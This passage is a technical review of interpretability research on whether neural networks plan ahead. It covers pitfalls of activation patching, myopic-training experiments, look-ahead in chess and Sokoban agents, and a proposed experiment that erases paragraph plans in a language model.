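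An intervention can produce an unnatural activation even if every inserted value is natural on its own. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the origin. Swapping the component along one direction between two stories' activations could create an unnatural combination in the same way.

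Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is inactive for natural inputs but can affect the output. They illustrate this with a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if the summed output of three units is positive. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. When they add the average difference between A and B to one of the two B inputs, the sum becomes 0.5, the same as for a natural A input. But the whole sum comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

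Ma and Rui, and Maar and colleagues, also steered rhymes with average differences multiplied by 1.5. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. The example shows that a correct rhyme isn't enough to show that the model produced it by its usual route. It doesn't show that such steering results are wrong.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how swapping a single direction can produce exactly the predicted output through a component that normally contributes nothing. Their example is a small network, which we can arrange as a direct route from the input x to the output plus a side component with two units, h₁ = x and h₂ = 0. The output is

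y = x + 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The network therefore copies its input, and the side component has no effect.

Now take a recipient run with x = 1 and a donor run with x = 5. The side component is (1, 0) in the recipient and (5, 0) in the donor. The experimenter swaps the value along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which is 1/√2 in the recipient and 5/√2 in the donor:

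patched component = (1, 0) + (4/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2)

y = 1 + 2 · 2 = 5

After the swap along v, the output is exactly the donor's, but only because the difference in h₁ pushed h₂ to 2, a value it never has in a normal run. If the experimenter replaces the whole component with the donor's (5, 0), the output stays at 1. The swap along v is therefore misleading evidence that v carries the input to the output.

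Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden layer of an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

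| What they swapped | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its causally disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no influence on the MLP's output, like h₁ in the example. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on what the MLP learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because every update to a token's vector passes through it. They also recommend checking the result by other means.

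Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and dispute the test in the table's second row. In the original network, everyone agrees that the direct route, a third hidden unit h₃ with direction (0, 0, 1), is the genuine one. The part of this direction with no effect on the output is (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Swapping along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This removes 80% of a genuine direction's effect, so the direction would count as an illusion under the test.

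They also point out that swapping the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. The difference between logits can halve while the probabilities barely change, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of this size still matters, because three such components together would change the answer.

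The counterexample is a good reason not to rely on the second row alone, but it does not affect the comparison with the whole vector. In the small network, replacing all three hidden units gives the donor's output, whereas replacing the whole MLP layer in GPT-2 slightly strengthened the original answer. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP might contain two meaningful signals that cancel out, though they think this is unlikely. In either case, the layer's output as a whole does not determine which name GPT-2 chooses, and the direction DAS found there is poor evidence of how the model normally chooses it.

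Planning experiments that patch a single direction should also patch the whole residual vector. Ma and Rui's newline patch replaced the whole vector, so this particular illusion cannot explain their result.

### Hidden pathways in larger models

To test how well such errors can be detected, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The test prompts required a choice between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". The pathways stayed inactive on all of these prompts, but an intervention could activate them by pushing later layers into an unusual state. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

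For the pronouns, looking for those interventions among the ones that moved activations furthest from normal worked worse than guessing. Two common measures of that distance had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in activations was often enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route took a larger one.

A better test reran the model while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range from normal runs that gave the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

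Liu and Chen then applied this test to the original models, where it flagged none of the successful whole-vector patches and at most 0.8% of the successes of any standard method. This is only partly reassuring about ordinary patching, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range. Searching for a direction that works, as DAS does, is riskier. When DAS was trained on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on pronouns came mainly from those pathways.

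### Inserting a plan and removing it

Inserting a different plan tests *sufficiency*, whether the information at that place is enough to produce the corresponding text. Removing the plan tests *necessity*, whether the model fails to produce the text without it. Suppose that four models all write about the topic named in the prompt, and that an experimenter changes only the newline:

| How the model gets its topic | After inserting another topic | After erasing the topic |
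|---|---|---|
| From the newline only | Switches topic | Loses the topic |
| From the newline, with the prompt as a backup | Switches topic | Keeps the topic |
| From the prompt, unless an unnatural newline state overrides it | Switches topic | Keeps the topic |
| From the prompt only | Keeps the topic | Keeps the topic |

The second and third models give the same results in both tests, but only the second uses the newline when it writes without intervention. If inserting a plan succeeds but removing it fails, the model could therefore have a real plan with a backup, or the result could be an artefact of the intervention. To tell these apart, the experimenter also has to account for the prompt.

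Most planning studies have better evidence of sufficiency than of necessity. Ma and Rui redirected most lines in Gemma-3-27B by patching the newline, but did not test whether the model could rhyme without the newline's information. Maar and colleagues' blocked-attention experiment suggests that it can, so Gemma-3-27B could be like either the second or the third model in the table. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, injecting a planned word usually made the line end with it. Suppressing "rabbit" produced "habit", which still rhymes, so the model needed the "rabbit" features to write that word but not to rhyme. Jung and colleagues pushed stories towards and away from social events but did not erase the direction they used.

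Hanna and Ameisen have the best evidence that the features they study are necessary. Removing the features for a planned noun made the correct "an" less likely, and suppressing the "end of line" features stopped most Qwen3 couplets from rhyming. The second result shows that the model needs those features to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line, but not that it had already chosen a word.

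## Whether planning improves performance

To find out whether planning helps, researchers need a measure of performance. Couplets are supposed to rhyme, so they got worse when Hanna and Ameisen stopped Qwen3 models from retrieving a rhyme. Most text has no such requirement, and a plan could control what a paragraph is about without making it any better. Studies of training have used prediction error as the measure, and studies of game-playing networks have used the quality of play.

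### Training a model that cannot prepare

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why activations contain information about later text. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one token that is useful only for later tokens. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes features because they help predict the next token, and the same features also help with later ones. At the word "fright" in the couplet, working out which words rhyme with it would be pre-caching, because it doesn't help predict the comma that follows. A representation of the line's frightened mood may help predict both the next few words and the rest of the poem, which would make it a breadcrumb.

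A model can learn to pre-cache because errors at later tokens also adjust the computation at earlier ones. Let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ the loss on the prediction it makes at position j. The training signal is then

gradient = Σᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

Myopic training keeps the first sum and drops the second. Later positions can still read earlier activations through attention, but training no longer makes those activations more useful to them. The cost of this restriction is the myopia gap:

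myopia gap = loss after myopic training − loss after normal training

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which preparation should help. A two-layer transformer read a sequence of random numbers x. At each position, it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers with probability p, and otherwise the current number. The efficient solution is to compute sin(10x) once for each number, when it arrives, and add up the stored values later. Probes found sin(10x) in the normally trained model after the first layer, as this solution requires.

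With p at 1%, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions needs a given value. The model still learned to compute these values. Its loss, divided by p, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache values even when those values usually go unused.

The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on web text, in sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. The gap of 0.12 means the myopic model gave the actual next token about 11% less probability on average (geometric mean). A model with no access to earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model achieved about 94% of the normal model's reduction in loss from context.

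In another test, a model took its earlier activations from the normally trained GPT-2 and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the normally trained model's. GPT-2 therefore seems to give up very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models.

They also found that the gap grew with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They started myopic training of these models from normally trained checkpoints, so the myopic versions may have kept some of their ability to pre-cache, or may have had too little time to adapt without it. The trend is suggestive, but the size of the gap in the larger models is hard to interpret.

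### Later tests of preparation

These results date from 2024 and concern small models, and later work complicates them. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny transformers on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap is six times as large as in GPT-2, even though these models were very small, so model size is not the only factor.

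Part of the difference may come from the method. Wu and colleagues blocked the training signal before the key and value matrices, so these matrices could still learn which information to pass on from earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the signal after those matrices, so the matrices learn only from their use at the current position. This heavier restriction could raise the loss for reasons that have little to do with planning.

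Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching but simple syntax does not. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model. Their evidence on coherence is the difference in loss, which only indirectly measures how well the models write.

They also ran an experiment on Gemma 2 2B that bears directly on planning probes. They removed features from a sparse autoencoder one at a time and compared the effects on later predictions and on the next one:

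Q = total change in predictions for later tokens / change in the prediction for the next token

A feature with a high Q mostly serves later tokens. A separate linear map was trained to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, much as a planning probe does. It relied less on features with a high Q than on features that mostly serve the next token. A probe that predicts future text may therefore be reading features that mostly serve the next token. This is only a correlation across many features, and a linear map can neglect a feature because others carry the same information.

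Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, took the opposite approach and made preparation easier. In a normal transformer, the same activations have to both predict the next token and store information for later ones. Monea and colleagues added an extra position after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra position, while the original position stores information for the rest of the text. Later tokens can read an extra position only within a short window, 64 tokens in most experiments.

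They trained models with 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters from scratch. The new design had a lower loss at every size, and the advantage grew from 0.042 in the smallest model to 0.068 in the largest. Average accuracy on five standard benchmarks rose by 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points. Since the extra positions also give the model more computation, a control used the same number of positions but let one set do both jobs. The results for the largest models were:

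| Design | Loss | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.458 | 63.2% |
| Extra positions, both jobs together | 2.410 | 64.8% |
| Extra positions, jobs separated | 2.390 | 66.3% |

Monea and colleagues say that separation matters more than the extra computation. But in the largest model, 0.048 of the 0.068 improvement in loss also appeared in the control, which leaves 0.020 for separation. On the benchmarks, separation accounts for about half of the gain. Each figure comes from a single training run, though three repeated runs of a smaller model confirmed that the design beat the control.

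The result is good evidence that predicting and storing compete for the same activations and that better storage improves a model's answers. The stored information could be about anything in the preceding text, so the improvement may not come from plans.

### What the myopia gap includes

The myopia gap measures the value of all the preparation a model learns to do, much of which is not planning in any ordinary sense. In an example from Rofin and colleagues, a model reads random tokens and must then continue with the tokens that most often followed "A". To do this, each position must record whether the token before it was "A". That record doesn't help predict the next random token, and two-layer models could not learn the task with myopic training. Myopic training would also prevent a language model from learning many useful ways of looking things up in earlier text, even if the model never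 represented a future word.

The gap is also weak evidence about any one decoded signal. Suppose a model represents the next paragraph's topic at the newline because the topic helps it choose the paragraph's first word, and then uses attention to retrieve the topic from the newline throughout the paragraph. This representation is a breadcrumb, so myopic training could produce it too, and it would add nothing to the gap even though the whole paragraph depends on it. A model with a large gap, meanwhile, might not use the topic signal that a probe finds.

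Averaging over tokens can also hide an important effect. If planning triples the probability of one token in every hundred and doesn't change the rest, the average loss falls by log(3)/100, or about 0.011. That is less than a tenth of the gap in GPT-2, but the affected token might be the rhyme in a couplet or the conclusion of an argument.

The two myopic experiments on natural text also trained on short sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, or roughly fifty words, which is too short to reward a model for preparing its next paragraph while it finishes a long one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found with grammar and path-finding that how far ahead a model prepares depends on what the task requires.

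Finally, loss measures how well a model predicts text that someone else has written. At every step, the model receives the real preceding words, including those that lead up to a rhyme or a conclusion. When it generates its own text, it has to continue from the words it has already produced, and a poor early choice may make the later text worse. Bad planning could therefore harm the model's own writing more than its loss indicates.

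### Look-ahead in chess

In chess, an experimenter can change one internal signal and check whether the network still finds the best move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines its policy network with a program that searches through possible continuations. To see whether the network itself looks ahead, they left out the search and used only the policy network, a 15-layer transformer that takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move.

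They chose about 22,500 puzzles with a single winning move that Leela found and a weaker network missed. The best line in each puzzle has at least three moves, which are the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. A probe predicted the third move from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what Leela had learned rather than from the probe itself.

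The policy network treats each of the 64 squares as a token position, so a plan might be found in the activations at particular squares. Jenner and colleagues changed each puzzle slightly in a way that altered Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed puzzle into the original, one square at a time, and measured the log odds of the correct first move, log(p / (1 − p)).

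In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no obvious role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. One attention head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, and cutting that link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

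Since each puzzle has one winning move, a lower probability for that move means worse play. The patches therefore show that information about a future move helps Leela choose well now. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult tactical positions that Leela had solved, so the experiment doesn't measure how much look-ahead contributes in an ordinary game, where many good moves need no calculation.

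*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes found information about both, although accuracy for the seventh was low. The effects of patching depended strongly on the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified was most important when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, capturing the piece that had just moved.

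Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose the other. This is better evidence of look-ahead than a drop in the probability of one move, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce another sensible move so often.

### A correct plan and a wrong move

Leela can also compute the right continuation and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations after each layer into the part of the network that chooses the move, to find the move Leela would have played at that stage. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the full network chose a different one.

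Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela had solved. Patching the third move's square or cutting the attention link still lowered the probability of the correct first move. The look-ahead was therefore making the correct move more likely, but other influences outweighed it.

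Many of the missed solutions were sacrifices, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the missed solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

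The steering recovered solutions that the network had already found, but it also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. A push towards riskier moves will often help in puzzles, where the winning move tends to be surprising, so not all of the recovered solutions are evidence of a suppressed plan.

In complete games between versions of the network, the full network was rated about 600 points higher than a version that played the moves preferred one layer earlier. The late-layer computation that makes the network fail some puzzles may therefore help in normal play, and an experimenter who tested only puzzles could misjudge its value.

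Similarly, when a model writes, a newline might contain a good plan for the next paragraph, but later layers might shift the output toward a more conventional one. Sandmann and colleagues point to related cases in which a language model's intermediate layers contain a correct answer, but late layers override it because the prompt gave false examples.

### Changing a route in Sokoban

The clearest example of an altered plan making performance worse comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error on an 8-by-8 board. The network has separate activations for each square and carries them from one step to the next.

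For every square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the board itself. Together, the predictions often traced a complete route from each box to a target.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a longer one. The agent normally took the short route. To change its plan, they added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and the direction for the appropriate move to squares at the start of the longer route. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The table gives the average success rate for interventions on each of the network's three layers.

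| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent still played competently but took a longer route, as we would expect if the intervention had replaced a good plan with a worse one. General damage to the agent would be hard to reconcile with this result. Still, random directions diverted the agent about 30% of the time, and the researchers repeated the "never" signal at every step. The intervention may therefore have acted partly as a barrier on the short route, whether or not it also changed a plan for the whole level.

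Replacing a good plan with a bad one also doesn't show how well the agent would play without a plan. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This correlation fits the idea that better plans lead to better play, but the extra computation could also help in other ways. Bush and colleagues tested more directly whether a better plan helps by trying to steer the agent towards the best behaviour in levels it normally fails. They report that the results support a causal role for the plans.

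In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation of the network's plan that causally affects its actions and predicts them about 50 steps ahead. Training encourages the network to sometimes move in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes its last steps, so another route can take over.

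### Why games are easier to judge than prose

Chess and Sokoban have rules that determine whether an outcome is good. An engine can confirm that a chess puzzle has one winning move, and anyone can count the steps in a Sokoban solution. Cruz makes the same comparison and notes that what counts as correct is often ambiguous for a language model. Two editors may disagree about which of two paragraphs is better, and both may be good.

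Because of the rules, researchers can also check the plan itself. If a probe decodes a route that pushes a box into a corner, the plan is bad whatever the agent does next. But a decoded topic such as "the history of public transport" is neither good nor bad until the model has written the text.

Researchers also have a better idea of where to intervene in a game-playing network than in a language model. Future moves involve particular squares, and these networks have separate activations for each square, so an experimenter can change the plan for one square without changing the rest of the board. In a language model, a single vector at a newline may contain information about topic, tone and length, and copies of each may exist elsewhere.

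The output is also simpler in these games than in writing. In the chess experiments, the network reads one position and chooses one move. A language model makes a hundred or more choices to write a paragraph, and each becomes input for the next, so an intervention can affect quality through a chance change to an early word. Sokoban also involves long sequences of actions, but the researchers could design levels with only two sensible routes. The good versions of a paragraph can't be listed in a comparable way.

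Finally, training favors good planning in these networks. The Sokoban agent learned from rewards for solving levels, and Leela's policy network learned to match the results of a strong search. A language model first learns to predict human writing, including bad writing. A plan that helps it predict a rambling essay would lower its loss without making the essay better. Later training may reward better answers, but it is an open question whether this makes the model's plans more useful.

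### Content and quality in studies of language

Studies of language models have used several outcomes that are easy to mistake for quality:

| Outcome | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lines that rhyme | Correctness on a narrow task | Whether the line makes sense or is worth reading |
| Choice between "a" and "an" | Correctness of one word | The rest of the sentence |
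| Match with an intended or original topic | Content | Whether the text is accurate or well argued |
| Flags for repetition or broken text | Severe damage | Errors and weak reasoning in fluent text |
| Prediction loss | Fit to existing text | The quality of the model's own writing |
| Benchmark accuracy | Correct answers to short questions | The quality of longer writing |

Rhyme and article choice are the most similar to outcomes in games, because each has a clear standard of success. When an intervention on planning features makes "an accountant" less likely, it makes the model's grammar worse. A plan can therefore help a model meet a local constraint, but most of what makes an essay good does not depend on such constraints.

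Topic match is much weaker evidence of quality. The ratings Pochinkov and colleagues collected for ParaScopes compare a decoded paragraph with the one the model originally wrote. If the original was dull and inaccurate, a decoder that reproduced its faults would score well. The comparison measures what the activations contain, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

When a user asks about a particular subject, staying on topic can be part of quality. A paragraph on cycle lanes is a poor answer to a question about bus fares, however well written it is. An intervention that changes the topic will therefore lower a rating of how well the text answers the prompt, but this would not show that the plan had made the writing more coherent or the facts more accurate. If the prompt leaves the subject open, the same change of topic may not affect quality.

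Flags for damaged text, such as those in the story experiment by Jung and colleagues, don't detect subtler faults like a pointless ending. If steering increases the number of flags, that also isn't evidence that the plan had been helping, since strong steering can damage text for reasons unrelated to the plan.

None of the main experiments on plans in language models rated ordinary prose after removing a decoded plan. Hanna and Ameisen came closest. They read the lines that Qwen3 wrote without its rhyme features, but they did not score them, and the lines were from couplets rather than prose.

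## An experiment on paragraph plans and output quality

To fill this gap, an experimenter could remove the decoded plan at a paragraph break, let the model continue, and have people judge the continuation. The hypothetical design below uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a version of the TAE ParaScope, the linear decoder that recovered the next paragraph's subject most often.

### Texts, decoder and erasure

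The prompts follow a pattern from Pochinkov and colleagues. Each asks for one paragraph about cleaning a house and a second about something unrelated, such as the symptoms of kidney disease, so that the first paragraph doesn't reveal the second topic. The experimenter also supplies the first few words of the second paragraph, for example "One thing to know is that", so that its first word doesn't reveal the topic either.

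1. Generate 10,000 texts up to the paragraph break and sample ten second paragraphs for each. Encode the paragraphs with SONAR and average the ten vectors.
2. Reduce each average from 1,024 numbers to the 32 components that vary most between texts.
3. At every layer, fit a linear map from the residual stream at the break to these 32 numbers. Check that it beats a text-only baseline.
4. On new texts, erase the decoded subspace from the break's vector after every layer, fitting each layer's eraser on activations already edited in the layers below.
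5. Train fresh decoders, linear and nonlinear, on the edited activations. Continue only if they do no better than chance.
6. Let the model write the second paragraph.

The averaging in step 1 matters because the state at the break cannot contain the outcomes of random choices the program has not yet made. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) makes a similar point about models that write code for simple pictures. Many layouts would satisfy the same prompt, so a single output is only one sample of what the model might draw.

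Step 2 limits how much the erasure damages the model. Llama's residual stream has 3,072 dimensions, and a map to 1,024 numbers could use a third of them. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in a small transformer with 128 entries per vector, erasing 32 random directions reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on a bracket-counting task by 4%, and erasing 100 reduced it by 59%.

Step 3 differs from the original TAE ParaScope, which reads the separate outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. The experimenter has to fit the decoder to the residual stream because that is what later tokens read. Jiang warns that it is easy to probe one vector and edit another without noticing.

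Without step 5, a null result would mean little. After Jiang removed a single probe direction from small models, a new probe did as well as the old one. On two tasks that require tracking a changing state, removing one direction reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing directions until probes failed, or until 100 were gone, reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. An experimenter who stopped after one direction would have concluded that the models did not need the information.

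The same problem occurs in larger models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed directions that identify the language of a text. The original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, while retrained probes were still almost perfectly accurate.

### Four versions of each paragraph

The model writes each second paragraph under four conditions, with the same random seeds:

- **Untouched.** Nothing changes.
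- **Plan erased.** The experimenter removes the decoded subspace at the break in every layer.
- **Random subspace erased.** The experimenter removes 32 random directions instead, scaling the change so that the activation moves equally far.
- **Plan swapped.** The values in the decoded subspace come from another text on the same topic but with a different angle, such as the treatment of kidney disease instead of its symptoms.

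The main comparison is between the second and third conditions, because both disturb the model by the same amount. The swap leaves the paragraph break with a plan the model produced for a real text. If erasure harms the paragraph but the swap does not, the model may need some plan at the break, but not specifically the original one. Alternatively, erasure may harm the paragraph because it leaves the model in an unnatural state.

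*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) gives an example of a clear result. It studies how a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. Erasing one direction left at most 15% of this influence in 19 instruction-tuned models, while erasing a random direction left 75% to 106%. The erasure covered every token position, so it removed the information both where the models stored it and where they used it. Erasing a plan only at the break is narrower and leaves the model more ways to compensate.

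### Blocking the prompt

The most obvious way around it is the prompt, which names the topic, so the experimenter repeats the runs while preventing tokens after the break from attending to the prompt. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of how irrelevant images distract models, describes the standard method. The experimenter sets the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding attention weights zero and leaves all other connections in place.

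The block should cover every layer, because information can bypass a single blocked layer. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies the method to models that control robots, blocks a window of neighbouring layers for this reason. The paragraph break must still attend to the prompt, or no plan could form there. A control run blocks an equal number of prompt tokens that do not name the topic.

Crossing erasure with blocking gives four cells. The table shows whether the second paragraph stays on its assigned topic.

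| Where the model gets the topic | Plan intact, prompt visible | Plan erased, prompt visible | Plan intact, prompt blocked | Plan erased, prompt blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The break only | On topic | Off topic | On topic | Off topic |
| Either one (redundant plan) | On topic | On topic | On topic | Off topic |
| The prompt only (unused plan) | On topic | On topic | Off topic | Off topic |
| Both together | On topic | Off topic | Off topic | Off topic |
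| Somewhere else | On topic | On topic | On topic | On topic |

Erasing the plan alone has no effect whether the plan is redundant or unused. Blocking the prompt distinguishes the two cases, because the model then stays on topic only if it has a usable plan at the paragraph break.

Gandikota and colleagues measured a case of redundancy in their vision-language model. When they blocked one route by which a letter in an image could reach the answer, the model still gave its original answer in 96.4% of cases. When they also blocked a second route, it did so in 2.6%.

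Suppose erasure lowers topic match from 92% to 90% with the prompt visible, and from 80% to 15% with it blocked. Erasure then lowers topic match by 63 percentage points more when the prompt is blocked, which is strong evidence that the break and the prompt can substitute for each other.

Even this would not show that the model uses the break when it can also read the prompt, because it might use the break only when the experimenter blocks the prompt. The swap can test this, since the prompt asks for symptoms while the break contains a plan about treatment. If the paragraph moves towards treatment with the prompt visible, the break has some influence. If it does not, the plan is at most a backup for when the model can't read the prompt.

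Blocking also cannot remove the prompt's influence on text the model has already written. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), after a small Qwen model had written 512 tokens, a classifier that saw only 32 generated tokens still identified the prompt's language 81% of the time. The first words had been in that language, and each later word continued from them. Similarly, once "kidney" appears in a paragraph, the rest can stay on topic without the break or the prompt. The experimenter should therefore also record the probability of topical words immediately after the fixed opening, before the paragraph itself contains clues to the topic.

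### Measuring content and quality separately

For content, judges who do not know the condition record each paragraph's topic and angle. Jung and colleagues took the same precaution when they labelled the events in steered stories. Quality needs several measures:

- **Blind preference.** A reader sees two paragraphs written for the same prompt, in random order, and picks the better one.
- **Factual score.** A checker counts the share of verifiable claims that are correct.
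- **Task score.** A checker records whether the paragraph has the right length and covers the points the prompt asked for.
- **Likelihood.** The unmodified model computes the average log probability of each token, given the original prompt and everything before that token.

Only half of the readers should see the prompt, to help show whether readers give lower ratings because the text leaves the assigned topic or because the writing is worse. Some prompts should also leave the second topic open, so that changing it does not violate an instruction.

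Likelihood is the weakest of the four measures because repetitive text can score well and a good paragraph on an unexpected topic will score badly. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) reports a related problem with a text generator that samples an explicit plan before writing. When each plan was replaced with the average plan, the documents were 11% to 13% shorter and changed topic more often. Differences in perplexity, a measure based on likelihood, ranged from −16% to +22% depending on the model and the stretch of text scored, even after adjusting for how varied the text was. The researchers found these differences hard to attribute to the plan alone. In the paragraph experiment, likelihood is best used to flag possible broken text.

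The next table gives the main readings, comparing plan erasure with random erasure while the prompt is visible.

| Content | Quality | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model does not need this copy of the plan. The blocked runs show whether it is redundant or unused. |
| Changed | Unchanged | The plan affects what the model writes about but does not make the writing better. |
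| Changed | Worse, but only for readers who see the prompt | The plan helps the model follow instructions. |
| Changed | Worse for all readers and on open prompts | The plan affects content and probably improves the writing. |
| Unchanged | Worse | The subspace carries something else that matters, such as structure or tone, or its removal does specific damage. |

If both kinds of erasure make the text much worse than the untouched runs, the intervention is too strong, and the experimenter should repeat it with fewer directions. The conclusion in the fourth row also needs support from the swap, because if paragraphs with a swapped plan are as good as untouched ones, erasure may do its damage by leaving the subspace without a natural value.

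### How many comparisons the experiment needs

If the plan makes no difference to quality, readers should prefer the paragraph with the intact plan half of the time. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true preference p, the number of independent comparisons is approximately

n = [ (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a true preference of 55%,

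n = [ (0.98 + 0.84 × 0.497) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 780

and for 60%,

n = [ (0.98 + 0.84 × 0.490) / 0.10 ]² ≈ 194

Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many comparisons. These figures exclude ties, so if readers call 30% of pairs equal and the experimenter discards those, detecting a 55% preference takes about 1,120 pairs in total.

The comparisons must also be independent. Five readers' judgements of the same pair of paragraphs are not, because the readers all respond to the same text. With m judgements per pair and a correlation r between them, the number of judgements required grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With five judgements per pair and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the experimenter needs about 1,400 judgements on 280 pairs.

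Failing to find a difference does not show that quality is intact, so that conclusion needs a different test. The experimenter could decide beforehand that a preference between 45% and 55% is too small to matter, then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies within that range. If readers truly have no preference, the check needs about 860 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of passing. A small study that finds "no significant difference" could not support the second row of the table.

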